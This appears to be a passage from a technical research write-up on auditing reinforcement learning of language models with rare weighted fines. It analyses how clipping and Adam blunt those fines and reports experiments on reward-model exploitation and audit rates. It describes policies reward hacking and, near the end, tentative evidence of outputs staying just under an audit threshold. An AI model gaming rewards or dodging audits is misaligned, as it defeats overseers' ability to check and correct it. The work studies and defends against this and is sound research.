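Ratios can still leave the range 0.8 to 1.2, because the clip acts only on the next gradient and one large step can overshoot. With a learning rate ten times higher, the first update after a fine of 200 would take the ratio from 1 to 0.14. The clip would then set the gradient to zero, which would not bring the ratio back.

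Updates from other outputs can also change a clipped token's probability, because all outputs share the same parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that a ratio already outside its limit moves further out if the gradient of the whole batch points that way. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, though the upper limit was 1.2. Momentum can contribute, because it carries earlier gradients into the current step.

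For a fined hack, this sharing can move the ratio in either direction. Other caught hacks that begin the same way push the ratio further below 0.8, while uncaught ones push it up. If it rises above 0.8, the fine applies again in full and acts as a ceiling on that token's ratio for the rest of the batch, provided that one of the remaining updates is strong enough to pull it back.

### Dual clipping

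When the advantage is negative, the clipped objective does not limit the gradient at ratios far above 1. At a ratio of 4, an advantage of −199 produces the same gradient with respect to the token's log-probability as an advantage of −796 at a ratio of 1.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this when they trained an agent for the battle game *Honor of Kings* on data from many different versions of its policy. They added a second limit for negative advantages:

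L = max(min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A), cA), with c > 1.

The gradient is now also zero when ρ is above c. With c = 3, the ratio can at most triple the effect of a fine, so an advantage of −199 lowers the objective by at most 597. Dual clipping does not limit the fine itself. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) uses dual clipping to train driving policies on rare events such as collisions, and proves that it bounds the objective, assuming an earlier step has capped the advantages.

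Large ratios can appear even with one update per batch. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which a separate, low-precision calculation supplied the old log-probabilities. On unlikely tokens, rounding errors changed the log-ratio by up to several units, and an increase of 3 multiplies the ratio by about 20. In a few runs, the gradient norm jumped to between 100 and 100 billion, and the reward then fell to zero and never recovered. With dual clipping, the norm stayed below 5. The failures affected only base models trained with TinyLoRA, a method that adjusts very few parameters, so most trainers may never see them. But a penalty of 200 would make any such error 200 times as damaging as a reward of 1 would.

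*When to Stop Reusing* (2026) reports the same gap in GRPO when trainers reuse batches. A few rare tokens can then dominate the update and make the model collapse. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) limits the ratio for both positive and negative advantages, and its rule for negative advantages is the same as dual clipping. It did better than GRPO and dual-clip PPO on math problems.

When audits are slow, dual clipping can remove the fines that are needed most, those for hacks that training has been reinforcing. Suppose an audit takes an hour, and in that time the policy becomes four times as likely to write the token that starts the hack. The ratio is then 4, which is above c = 3, so the fine has no effect.

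One remedy is to measure the ratio from a more recent policy. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained web-browsing agents on outputs from slightly outdated policies and found that the age of the data alone triggered the clip at many tokens. They roughly halved the clip rate by centering the clip on a snapshot of the policy taken at the start of the current update and using a separate weight for the age of the data. *GIPO* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clip with a smooth weight, exp(−½(log ρ/σ)²), which shrinks the gradient as the ratio ρ moves away from 1 in either direction but never makes it exactly zero. With this weight, a late fine would still have some effect, though less if the policy had changed a lot.

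### What happens without the ratio clip

Ratio clipping lets the trainer reuse samples without moving the policy too far. Schulman and colleagues compared several versions of the training objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without clipping or another penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task.

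A clip does not make unlimited reuse safe either. Çağatan and colleagues found that GRPO became unstable at about 8 passes over each batch and had collapsed in most configurations by 16. They replaced the clip with a quadratic penalty:

L = ρA − (|A| / 2ε)(ρ − 1)².

This extended the range of stable training. For a negative advantage, the objective is highest at ρ = 1 − ε whatever the size of the fine, so fines of 20 and 200 still have the same stopping point. But if a large step overshoots that point, the penalty pulls the ratio back up, which the clip cannot do.

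To let each fine lower a hack's probability further, a trainer could loosen only the lower limit. Changing it from 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce the number of catches needed for a hundredfold reduction from 21 to 7. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the lower clip tends to preserve entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, so loosening it would probably make outputs less varied. The paper also describes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows ratios to rise further than they can fall. This asymmetry is unfavorable for audited training because the probability of uncaught hacks can rise further than that of caught ones can fall.

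The simplest option is to use each batch for a single update. The ratio clip then has no effect, and a fine counts once at full size. However, the trainer needs fresh samples, and possibly fresh audits, for every step.

### Gradient clipping

*High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2023) gives the usual formula for gradient clipping, where g is the gradient of the whole batch and λ is the limit on its length:

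g_clipped = min(1, λ/‖g‖) · g.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.0 as a typical limit on gradient length in reinforcement learning, with the length calculated over all parameters together. It warns that without this limit, one bad batch can produce a gradient 100 times the normal length and ruin the model in a single step.

Clipping preserves the direction of each batch's gradient, but it changes the balance between batches. Take the one-parameter policy from the earlier sections, with 64 hacks in a batch of 256 and p = 0.01, and add the features that distinguish one text from another. Suppose each output's score vector has length 10. For a hack, 0.75 of this lies along the shared direction of hacking and the rest is specific to that text, at right angles to the other texts. With a limit of 1, the batches look like this:

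| Hacks caught | Share of batches (rounded) | Push on hacking before clipping | Length of the gradient | Push on hacking after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | +0.19 | 0.4 | +0.19 |
| 1 | 34% | −0.40 | 7.8 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 11% | −0.98 | 11.0 | −0.09 |
| 3 or more | 3% | −1.57 or lower | 13.5 or more | about −0.12 |
| Average | | −0.19 | | +0.07 |

Clipping doesn't change the gradient of a batch without a catch, which is already short enough. A single catch makes the gradient almost eight times as long as the clipping limit, mostly because of features that have nothing to do with hacking in general, and clipping then shrinks the useful part by the same factor. The average step therefore favors the hack, as in the earlier example with gradients of +1 and −19. Clipping also cuts the influence of the other 255 outputs in a batch with one catch by 87%.

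At p = 0.1, the average push after clipping is about −0.09, which has the right sign but is half as strong as under a full audit. At p = 0.01, the clipping limit would have to be above about 3.3 for the average step to discourage hacking.

Theory supports a higher limit. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that clipped training with noisy gradients can settle at a point where the true gradient is not zero. A larger limit c reduces the size of that gradient from about σ, the standard deviation of the noise, to about σ²/c, but cannot bring it to zero. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) shows that if the noise has a maximum size and the limit is large enough relative to it, the average clipped gradient still points in a direction that improves the objective. With weighted fines, the maximum noise grows in proportion to 1/p, so the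 limit must grow at about the same rate for this guarantee to hold.

Some trainers set the clipping limit from recent gradients instead, for example at their 95th percentile. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example of how this can completely erase a rare gradient. The gradient at x is x + r with probability ω and x otherwise, so the true minimum is at x = −rω. If training starts at or above 0 and the limit is the (1 − ω) quantile, clipping shrinks every gradient of x + r to x, and training settles at 0, where the minimum would be without r. With a hack rate of 1% and p = 0.01, only about one batch in 39 contains a catch. A limit at the 95th percentile would cut the gradients of nearly all those batches to the length of an ordinary gradient.

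Raising the limit to 20 would leave almost every catch in the table unclipped, but it would also let through the bad batches that the limit is meant to stop. Dividing all rewards by 20 has the same effect on clipping. Adam largely cancels any constant scale, so the trainer does not need to raise the learning rate to compensate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests treating clipping on more than 20% of steps as a sign that the learning rate is too high or the batch too small. In the example above, the trainer would clip 47% of batches, and a larger batch would help because it would contain more catches.

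### Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) found in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* that PPO's gradients are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, and that the largest values come from negative advantages. They measured heavy-tailedness mainly by the kurtosis of the gradient lengths, which rises when a few values are far from the rest. They studied eight simulated control tasks, without audits or language models.

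On the first update after sampling, when all ratios are 1, the gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. Dividing out the advantages removed this pattern, so the advantages had caused it. Only the negative advantages had increasingly heavy tails. On later updates with the same batch, the ratios added further extreme values. PPO's clipping reduced the ratios' contribution but not the extreme advantages, which is consistent with the gradient formula above.

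Garg and colleagues then capped negative advantages, with a limit tuned for each task, and performance improved on five of the eight tasks. Many of the extreme values in their tasks were probably errors, because the evidence pointed to a value function that was too optimistic about actions with negative advantages. But in audited training, the same cap would remove the weighted fine, which is extreme because it stands in for the 99 hacks that nobody checked.

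The same problem affects their replacement for clipping. They divided each batch into blocks, averaged the gradient within each block and took the geometric median of those averages, the point with the smallest total distance to them. This nearly matched PPO's performance without any of PPO's clipping. But if one of eight blocks contains a caught hack, the median stays near the other seven. At p = 0.01, the average batch in the running example has 0.64 catches, so this method would discard most of the evidence against hacking.

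*Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) proposes a language-model training method that clips advantages. A trainer who combines such a method with weighted audits would need to clip the advantage before adding the fine.

### How Adam can move the wrong way

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the square of that gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

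Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square. When it minimizes a loss, it changes the parameter by −αm/√v, where α is the step size. This gives parameters with small gradients larger steps than plain gradient descent would. The decay rates are usually β₁ = 0.9 for m and β₂ = 0.999 for v, so v reflects roughly the last thousand steps.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a simple problem in which Adam ends at the worst possible point. A single parameter x must stay between −1 and 1. Its gradient is C, which is larger than 2, on every third step and −1 on the other two. The average gradient, (C − 2)/3, is positive, so the best value is x = −1. The example uses β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), so Adam gives little weight to past gradients.

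With C = 10, the gradient of 10 at the start of each cycle raises v to about 99, so Adam divides it by almost 10 and moves x down by about α. By the next step, v has dropped to 1.97, and the gradient of −1 moves x up by 0.71α. On the last step, v is close to 1, and x moves up by almost α. Each cycle therefore raises x by about 0.7α, until x reaches +1. Plain gradient descent would lower x by 8α per cycle.

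In the general proof, the large gradient can never move x by more than about α, because Adam divides it by an average that includes it. The two small gradients together always move x back at least as far. Reddi and colleagues also prove that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on some problem of this kind. In a random version with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the gradient was 1,010 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise. Adam again went to +1, although the average gradient was +0.2 and the best value was −1.

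### Adam and rare fines

In audited training, x corresponds to the log-odds of hacking, the rare large gradient to a batch with a catch and the frequent small ones to batches without. Suppose every batch contains exactly one hack and p = 0.01. The push on hacking is then +1 in a batch without a catch and −199 in a batch with one. If a catch comes exactly once every 100 batches and β₁ = 0, Adam settles into the following pattern, in multiples of α:

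| β₂ | Push from the catch | Push from the other 99 batches | Total per 100 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −9.75 | +4.97 | −4.78 |
| 0.99 | −7.96 | +5.13 | −2.83 |
| 0.95 | −4.46 | +10.17 | +5.71 |

With β₂ = 0.999, v averages over several catches, so it changes little between them. Adam then divides the fine and the small rewards by almost the same number, and training discourages hacking. With β₂ = 0.95, a common value in language-model pretraining, the last catch's contribution to v mostly decays before the next one, so Adam divides the small rewards by a smaller number than the fine. Real catches come at irregular intervals, which weakens the penalty further because v falls more during long gaps. At β₂ = 0.99, this irregularity reduces the combined effect of the fine and the rewards to roughly zero.

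Even with the longest memory, the correction is slow. Under a full audit, the push would be −1 in every batch, v would be 1 and Adam would move the log-odds by −100 over the same period. The weighted fine moves the log-odds less because it makes √v about 20 times larger and because the rewards for uncaught hacks cancel half of its effect.

The start of training is a bigger problem. Adam normally begins with v = 0 and corrects for this, so early on v is close to the plain average of the squared gradients. Before any catch, that average is 1, and each batch moves the policy a full step toward hacking. If the first catch comes in batch t, √v jumps to about 199/√t, and the fine moves the policy back by only √t steps. A first catch in batch 100 therefore undoes 10 of the 99 steps before it. At the long-run rate in the table, undoing the rest would take well over a thousand more batches. A trainer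 could avoid much of this by auditing everything at first, or by estimating v from batches with catches before the first update.

The analogy with Reddi and colleagues' example is loose. Their gradients follow a fixed pattern, whereas a policy that hacks more often also gets caught more often. In the random version of their example, the average gradient is tiny compared with the frequent one, while a fine of 200 at p = 0.01 makes the average gradient equal in size to the frequent one and opposite in sign. Adam also adjusts millions of parameters separately, and a fine inflates v only for the parameters that the caught text affects.

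Most important, catches are not rare in some settings. In the running example, with 64 hacks per batch, about half of all batches contain a catch even at p = 0.01. With β₂ = 0.999, v is then nearly constant, and the one-parameter policy moves away from hacking at about 37% of its speed under a full audit. The danger is greatest with small batches or when hacks are already uncommon. Gradient clipping usually comes before Adam, so Adam cannot restore any part of a fine that clipping has removed.

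### Changing the optimizer

Reddi and colleagues proposed *AMSGrad*, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current one. This prevents small gradients from regaining their influence between catches, and in the random example above AMSGrad reached the correct answer. Keeping the maximum is also a risk in audited training, because if a bug produces a single fine of 20,000, the affected parameters will learn more slowly for the rest of the run.

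Later work, including *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), has defended Adam as it is. The two positions can be reconciled because Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing β₁ and β₂. For a given problem, a β₂ closer to 1 may be enough, as it is in the table. When fines are rare, this suggests choosing β₂ so that Adam's running average of squared gradients, which spans about 1/(1 − β₂) steps, covers many catches. If one batch in 100 contains a catch, a β₂ of 0.999 covers about ten.

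Trainers may not need Adam. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, found that plain stochastic gradient descent matched or outperformed AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, in reinforcement learning for language models. This was surprising, because the plain method does poorly when large language models learn from fixed examples. With this method and no clipping, a weighted fine would keep its full average effect and all of its noise. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test rewards as extreme as these fines, and a learning rate that suits ordinary rewards could be far too high for them.

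## Does the same expected fine work equally well at every audit rate?

If only the average update mattered, a trainer could audit as rarely as the budget required and raise the fine to compensate. Agarwal and colleagues find the same trade-off in a model where the auditor is a second policy with its own rewards. At the mixed equilibrium, where neither policy gains by changing its behavior, the audit probability equals the first policy's gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between its normal reward and its punishment. If that gap is ten times as large, the auditor checks a tenth as often, and the product of the gap and the audit probability stays the same.

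Noise, gradient clipping and Adam can all make a policy depart from this rule, even if its gradient is unbiased. Their effects could be negligible or decisive in a real run, so the prediction needs a test that varies p and F while keeping pF fixed.

### A fine on unearned reward

Wang and colleagues, whose reward model led language models to invent details about nonexistent studies, ran such a test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, against a reward model built on the same base. They measured true quality by the *gold reward*, the average score from two larger reward models with 8 billion parameters each. To audit an output, they computed its gold reward. Both rewards use the same scale, on which one unit is a standard deviation among outputs from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

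The *rent* of an output, ρ, is its cheap reward z_p minus its gold reward z_g. An output that escapes an audit earns z_p. An audited output earns

z_g − F · max(0, ρ − τ),

where τ is a tolerance that 90% of outputs stayed below before training. F is therefore a rate per unit of excess rent instead of a fixed amount. Suppose τ is 1 and an output has a cheap reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5. Its rent is 1.5, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. If the trainer audits it, it earns −24.5 with F = 50, −9.5 with F = 20 and −2 with F = 5.

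Wang and colleagues paired these three values of F with audit probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2, so the expected fine, pF, was always 1. They chose this value after pilot runs of 150 steps. An expected fine of 1 closed 44% of the gap in rent between training without audits and training on gold reward alone, while expected fines of 0.1 and 0.3 closed 17% and 20%.

They ran each setting three times, for 600 steps of 64 prompts with 8 outputs each. They used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), in which the baseline for each output is the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. They did not divide advantages by a standard deviation, so the saturation that affects standard GRPO could not occur.

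Audits feed gold reward into training, so gold reward is no longer a neutral measure of the result. The main outcome was instead a *win rate*. Two language models from an unrelated family compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers from before reinforcement learning, with each pair presented in both orders.

| Training | p | F | Win rate | Gold reward | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
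| No audits | 0 | – | 0.666 | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| Audits with fines | 0.02 | 50 | 0.672 | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| Audits with fines | 0.05 | 20 | 0.709 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| Audits with fines | 0.2 | 5 | 0.714 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Audits without fines | 0.05 | 0 | 0.680 | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| Gold reward only | 1 | 0 | 0.757 | 2.24 | −0.26 |

Across the three settings with fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to read an interval above zero as favoring frequent audits, and one within ±0.03 as consistent with Becker's model. Each judge alone gave nearly the same slope.

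Most of the rise came between the 2% and 5% audit rates, which added 0.037, while going from 5% to 20% added only 0.005. The runs at 5% also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across seeds, compared with 0.004 at the other two rates. With three runs per rate, it is hard to tell a gradual improvement from a threshold somewhere below 5%.

### Less rent, but no better answers

The *capture index* is the share of the gain in cheap reward that gold reward does not match:

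1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in cheap reward).

The index is 0 if cheap reward and gold reward rise equally, and 1 if gold reward doesn't rise at all. When the model trains on gold reward alone, the index is negative because gold reward rises more than cheap reward. In one run without audits, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Formatting accounted for about a third of the rent added by training without audits.

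Rare, severe fines cut the index from 0.41 to 0.20 but barely changed the win rate with the judges. The index is a ratio, so it can fall without any improvement in quality. At p = 0.02, gold reward was only 0.05 higher than without audits. The reported figures imply that the gain in cheap reward was about a quarter smaller, so the fines did discourage rent.

By this measure, auditing 2% of outputs worked as well as auditing 5%. The capture indices were 0.20 and 0.21, and the gold rewards were also almost equal. Only the judges saw a difference. They may have noticed something that the gold reward models did not capture, since they agreed with the gold reward on only about 86% of test pairs. Still, the gap appears in only one of the two measures of quality, so it is weaker evidence than the slope alone suggests.

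### The average reward also changed

The expected fine was the same at all three rates, but the expected reward was not. An audit also replaces an output's cheap reward with its gold reward, and Wang and colleagues did not divide this replacement by p. Averaging over the audit draw gives

(1 − p) z_p + p z_g − pF · max(0, ρ − τ).

With pF = 1, raising either reward by one unit changes the average as follows:

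| p | Cheap reward +1, below tolerance | Cheap reward +1, above tolerance | Gold reward +1, below tolerance | Gold reward +1, above tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.98 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +1.02 |
| 0.05 | +0.95 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +1.05 |
| 0.2 | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +1.20 |

Above the tolerance, the expected fine exactly cancels the gain from more cheap reward, leaving only the effect of the replacement, which discourages rent ten times as strongly at p = 0.2 as at p = 0.02. Below the tolerance, where most outputs started, real improvements are also rewarded ten times as strongly at the higher audit rate. So in this experiment, even a risk-neutral learner with noiseless updates should do better with more frequent audits.

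Wang and colleagues checked for this by auditing 5% of outputs without fines, which gave a win rate of 0.680. The gold signal added 0.014 over no audits, and fines added another 0.029. They conclude that deterrence probably causes most of the effect. That conclusion is reasonable at 5%, although the standard deviations across seeds (0.006 and 0.008) make the 0.014 uncertain.

The control does not explain why a 20% audit rate did better than 2%, because it was not run at either rate. Training on gold reward alone gives another comparison, since it amounts to auditing everything without fines. If audits without fines have diminishing returns, the gold signal alone would add between 0.006 and 0.012 to the win rate at p = 0.02, and between 0.026 and 0.056 at p = 0.2. The actual gains, with fines, were 0.006 and 0.048. The gold signal could therefore account for between about a third and all of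 the difference between the two rates.

A cleaner test would keep the proxy reward and only subtract the fine. The average reward would then be z_p − pF · max(0, ρ − τ), which is the same at every audit rate if pF is held constant. Dividing the replacement by p would also work, but it would add more noise.

### Noise as an explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the variance of the training signal. The most extreme advantage was −28.7 at p = 0.02, −7.5 at p = 0.2 and −1.3 without audits. The rate F was ten times higher at p = 0.02 than at p = 0.2, but the most extreme advantage was less than four times larger in magnitude. This is probably because the trainer audited ten times as many outputs at p = 0.2 and so was more likely to find those with the most excess rent.

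As in GRPO without the division, a fine this large also raises the advantages of the other outputs for the same prompt. If the fined output has an advantage of −28.7, the other seven average +4.1, which is much larger than the differences in quality among them.

At the start of training, a tenth of the 512 outputs in a step exceeded the tolerance. The trainer would fine about one output per step at p = 0.02, compared with 2.6 at p = 0.05 and 10 at p = 0.2. If outputs are independent, 36% of steps at p = 0.02 would contain no fine, compared with 8% at p = 0.05 and almost none at p = 0.2. This is consistent with the jump in win rate between p = 0.02 and p = 0.05 but does not establish the cause.

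No run changed the noise while keeping the average reward fixed. One such run would use ten times as many outputs per step at p = 0.02, which would restore the number of fines per update to its level at p = 0.2. If noise is responsible, this should improve the result more than the same increase in batch size does at p = 0.2. Wang and colleagues' list of settings also omits the optimizer and any limit for gradient clipping. The noise may have harmed learning directly, or a later stage of the update may have shrunk the largest fines.

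The audit experiments used one small policy, one proxy reward model, English prompts and a single expected fine. The gold reward also comes from reward models, which may share weaknesses with the proxy. These results don't establish that a 2% audit rate is too low in general. For example, a larger batch would contain more fined outputs at the same rate.

### Random and targeted audits

More frequent audits did not always raise the win rate more per audit. Wang and colleagues calculate that random audits at p = 0.05 raised the win rate by 0.0028 per thousand audits, compared with about 0.0010 at p = 0.02 and 0.0008 at p = 0.2. Going from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but improved the win rate very little.

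They also tried auditing only suspicious outputs, with F = 20. They audited an output when the cheap reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model from another family did, and set the threshold to flag 5% of outputs before training. The win rate of 0.731 was the highest of any setting with partial audits. But the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed, which raised the audit rate to 8.2%. The gain per thousand audits was 0.0026, about the same as for random audits at 5%.

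A policy can avoid these audits by staying just under the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested for this with a method from tax research, where economists look for taxpayers who report income just below a threshold. They found 3.7% more outputs than expected just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so this is only tentative evidence of evasion.

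Two common remedies that require no audits did worse than leaving training unchanged. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 0.604, and using the lower of two reward models' scores lowered it to 0.614.

### Other experiments with a constant average penalty

In the digit-replacement task described earlier, Moya and colleagues audited all, half or a quarter of accepted answers and divided each caught hack's contribution by the audit probability. Final accuracy on test prompts, averaged over five runs, was:

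| Audit probability | Projected correction | Correction without projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 0.25 | 95.2% | 96.1% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation up to 4.6 points). With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293.

This supports the prediction less than it might seem to. Moya and colleagues rescaled each correction to a length based on the optimizer's step before applying it, and this rescaling cancels the division by the audit probability. They skipped the correction if a batch contained no caught hack. Rarer audits therefore led to fewer corrections of about the same size, whereas a weighted fine would have made each one larger.

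Li and colleagues did LeetCode runs with equal expected fines at different audit rates, but they divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the runs' expected gradients differed from the start.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the size of a penalty without audits. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. In one version, they drew the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. In another, it was always 3.6, the average of those values. The fixed penalty did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the random penalties acted partly as noise in the reward during training.

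Their model could see the penalty before answering, while a policy facing random audits cannot know which outputs the trainer will check. The model responded only weakly to the stated penalty. Its rate of saying "I don't know" varied by 8 percentage points across the stated penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately on each one.

The random penalties also varied much less than rare fines do. Their standard deviation was about equal to their mean, which is also true of a fixed fine when each hack has a 0.5 probability of being audited. At p = 0.02, a fixed fine's standard deviation is seven times its mean.

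## Corrections with less noise

At a given audit rate, the noise in a weighted reward depends on the size of each audit's correction and on which outputs the trainer audits. A trainer can therefore reduce the noise without auditing more outputs. Some methods do this and still match a full audit on average, while others introduce some bias.

### Correcting a prediction

Let Y be the reward that an output would get under a full audit, and Ŷ a prediction of Y that the trainer can compute for every output. With m equal to 1 if the trainer audits the output and 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is

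R = Ŷ + (m/p)(Y − Ŷ).

Since m/p averages 1, R averages Y however bad the prediction is. The variance of m/p is 1/p − 1, so the variance of R for a given output is

(1/p − 1)(Y − Ŷ)².

The noise therefore scales with the error of the prediction, and a perfect prediction would remove it at any audit rate.

The weighted fine already has this form, with the cheap reward as the prediction. In the running example, the prediction's error is 2 for a hack and 0 for any other output. We could instead weight the whole audited reward, giving an output that passes the cheap check Y/p if it is audited and 0 if it isn't. This is the same as predicting 0 for every passing output. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) notes the same relation between its corrected estimator and plain weighting.

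The table gives the average squared error of three predictions over all passing outputs. The variance is 9 times as large at p = 0.1 and 99 times as large at p = 0.01.

| Share of passing outputs that are hacks | Predict 0 (weight the whole reward) | Predict 1 (weighted fine) | Predict the average audited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

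At the start of the running example, half of the passing outputs are hacks, and the weighted fine is twice as noisy as weighting the whole reward. This ratio depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward would make whole-reward weighting about a hundred times noisier and leave the other two columns unchanged. The fine gets less noisy as hacks become rarer, while whole-reward weighting keeps adding noise to every correct solution.

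Unlike a baseline, the prediction can depend on the output itself, because the audits correct the prediction's errors. However, the trainer has to fit the predictor on earlier data. If the predictor trained on the current audits first and memorized them, Y − Ŷ would be zero for every audited output, so the correction would vanish and the policy would train on the uncorrected prediction.

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem: estimating how well a new treatment policy would work from past patients' records and imperfect expert opinions about treatments those patients did not receive. The estimate stays unbiased even when the experts are systematically wrong, as long as their opinions are used only to fit the prediction. If the opinions also enter the weighted correction, their bias carries over to the estimate. By the same logic, a trainer with a second,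 fallible checker should use it to improve Ŷ and not count its verdicts as audits.

### A test with misleading suggestions

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment with this correction. A language model with half a billion parameters learned to evaluate integer expressions, and each prompt included an answer from a "classmate" that was right only 30% of the time. The audit was a program that checked the final answer. Half of the proxy reward came from a predictor of correctness, fitted to 4,096 checked responses from the untrained model. The other half was a bonus for giving the classmate's answer.

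With the cheap reward alone, accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%, and the model ended up copying the suggestion almost every time. With every response checked, accuracy reached 98%. The table shows averages over three runs for rewards that used only some checks:

| Reward | Final accuracy, 5% checked | Average accuracy during training, 5% checked | Average accuracy during training, 20% checked |
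|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap reward, replaced by the true result when checked | 32.0% | 42.3% | 63.7% |
| Whole true reward, weighted | 97.5% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| Cheap reward with weighted correction | 96.5% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| The same, with more checks where larger errors were likely | 98.2% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| The same, with the cheap reward recalibrated on earlier checks | 98.1% | 94.9% | 95.8% |

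All four weighted rewards prevented the collapse and ended at similar accuracies. They differed mainly in how quickly the model learned, in the order the variance formula suggests. Suppose the predictor correctly gives a right answer a score of 1, but the answer differs from the classmate's, so the reward without a check is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. At a 5% checking rate, the corrected reward then has a variance of 19 · 0.25 = 4.75, compared with 19 for the weighted whole reward. Recalibration can reduce the error further, because earlier checks show that copying is rewarded too highly.

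The corrected rewards also relied on the 4,096 checks used to fit the predictor. With those included, the recalibrated version at 5% used 5,384 checks, about as many as the 5,060 used by the weighted whole reward at 20%. The recalibrated version still had a slightly higher average accuracy, 94.9% against 93.6%.

The task was a mild test of noise, since a 5% audit rate multiplies errors by only 20 and true rewards never exceed 1. The same formula gives much larger corrections at a 1% audit rate with a fine of 2.

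### Choosing which outputs to audit

The trainer can also vary the audit probability between outputs. Before an audit, it knows only what it can observe, such as the cheap score or whether a detector flagged the output. Let e² be the average squared error (Y − Ŷ)² among outputs that look the same in these respects. The audit draw then adds a variance of

E[e²/p] − E[e²].

Only the first term depends on the audit probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

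(E[e])² = (E[(e/√p) · √p])² ≤ E[e²/p] · E[p].

If the average audit rate E[p] is fixed, E[e²/p] cannot fall below (E[e])²/E[p]. It reaches this minimum when p is proportional to e. This is the rule from Ao and colleagues mentioned earlier, which survey statisticians call *Neyman allocation*. For a policy gradient, e² also includes the squared length of the score vector.

Suppose again that a detector flags 10% of passing outputs, and that 64% of flagged outputs and 4% of the others are hacks. With a weighted fine, e is 2 · √0.64 = 1.6 for flagged outputs and 2 · √0.04 = 0.4 for the others. The table compares audit rules that all check 10% of passing outputs on average. In the last column, a calibrated prediction replaces the unaudited reward. This prediction is the average audited reward in each class, which is −0.28 for flagged outputs and 0.92 for the others.

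| Audit rule | Flagged | Others | Added variance, weighted fine | Added variance, calibrated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all | 10% | 10% | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Best for the weighted fine | 30.8% | 7.7% | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| Best for the calibrated prediction | 21.4% | 8.7% | 2.45 | 1.78 |
| Proportional to the hack rate | 64% | 4% | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Detector example from earlier | 82% | 2% | 7.11 | 6.79 |

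With a weighted fine, auditing in proportion to the hack rate is exactly as noisy as auditing at random. Auditing 82% of flagged outputs is about twice as noisy, because each of the few hacks caught among the unflagged outputs then carries a fine of 100. A trainer who only wants to find as many hacks as possible would still prefer that rule.

With a calibrated prediction, audits are most useful where the trainer is uncertain. If every output in some class were a hack, the prediction would already be −1, and auditing it would add nothing. The calibrated prediction also makes targeting less important. It lowers the variance from 3.60 to 2.07 with uniform audits, and the best targeting then lowers it only to 1.78. This may be why targeting helped little in the arithmetic experiment, where it raised average accuracy from 93.8% to 94.2% at the 5% rate.

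In practice, the trainer has to estimate e from past audits, and a low estimate can perpetuate itself. If the first few audits of some class find no errors, its estimated e is zero, the rule stops auditing it, and the trainer never learns about hacks that appear there later. Ao and colleagues therefore set

p = λê, but at least p_min and at most 1,

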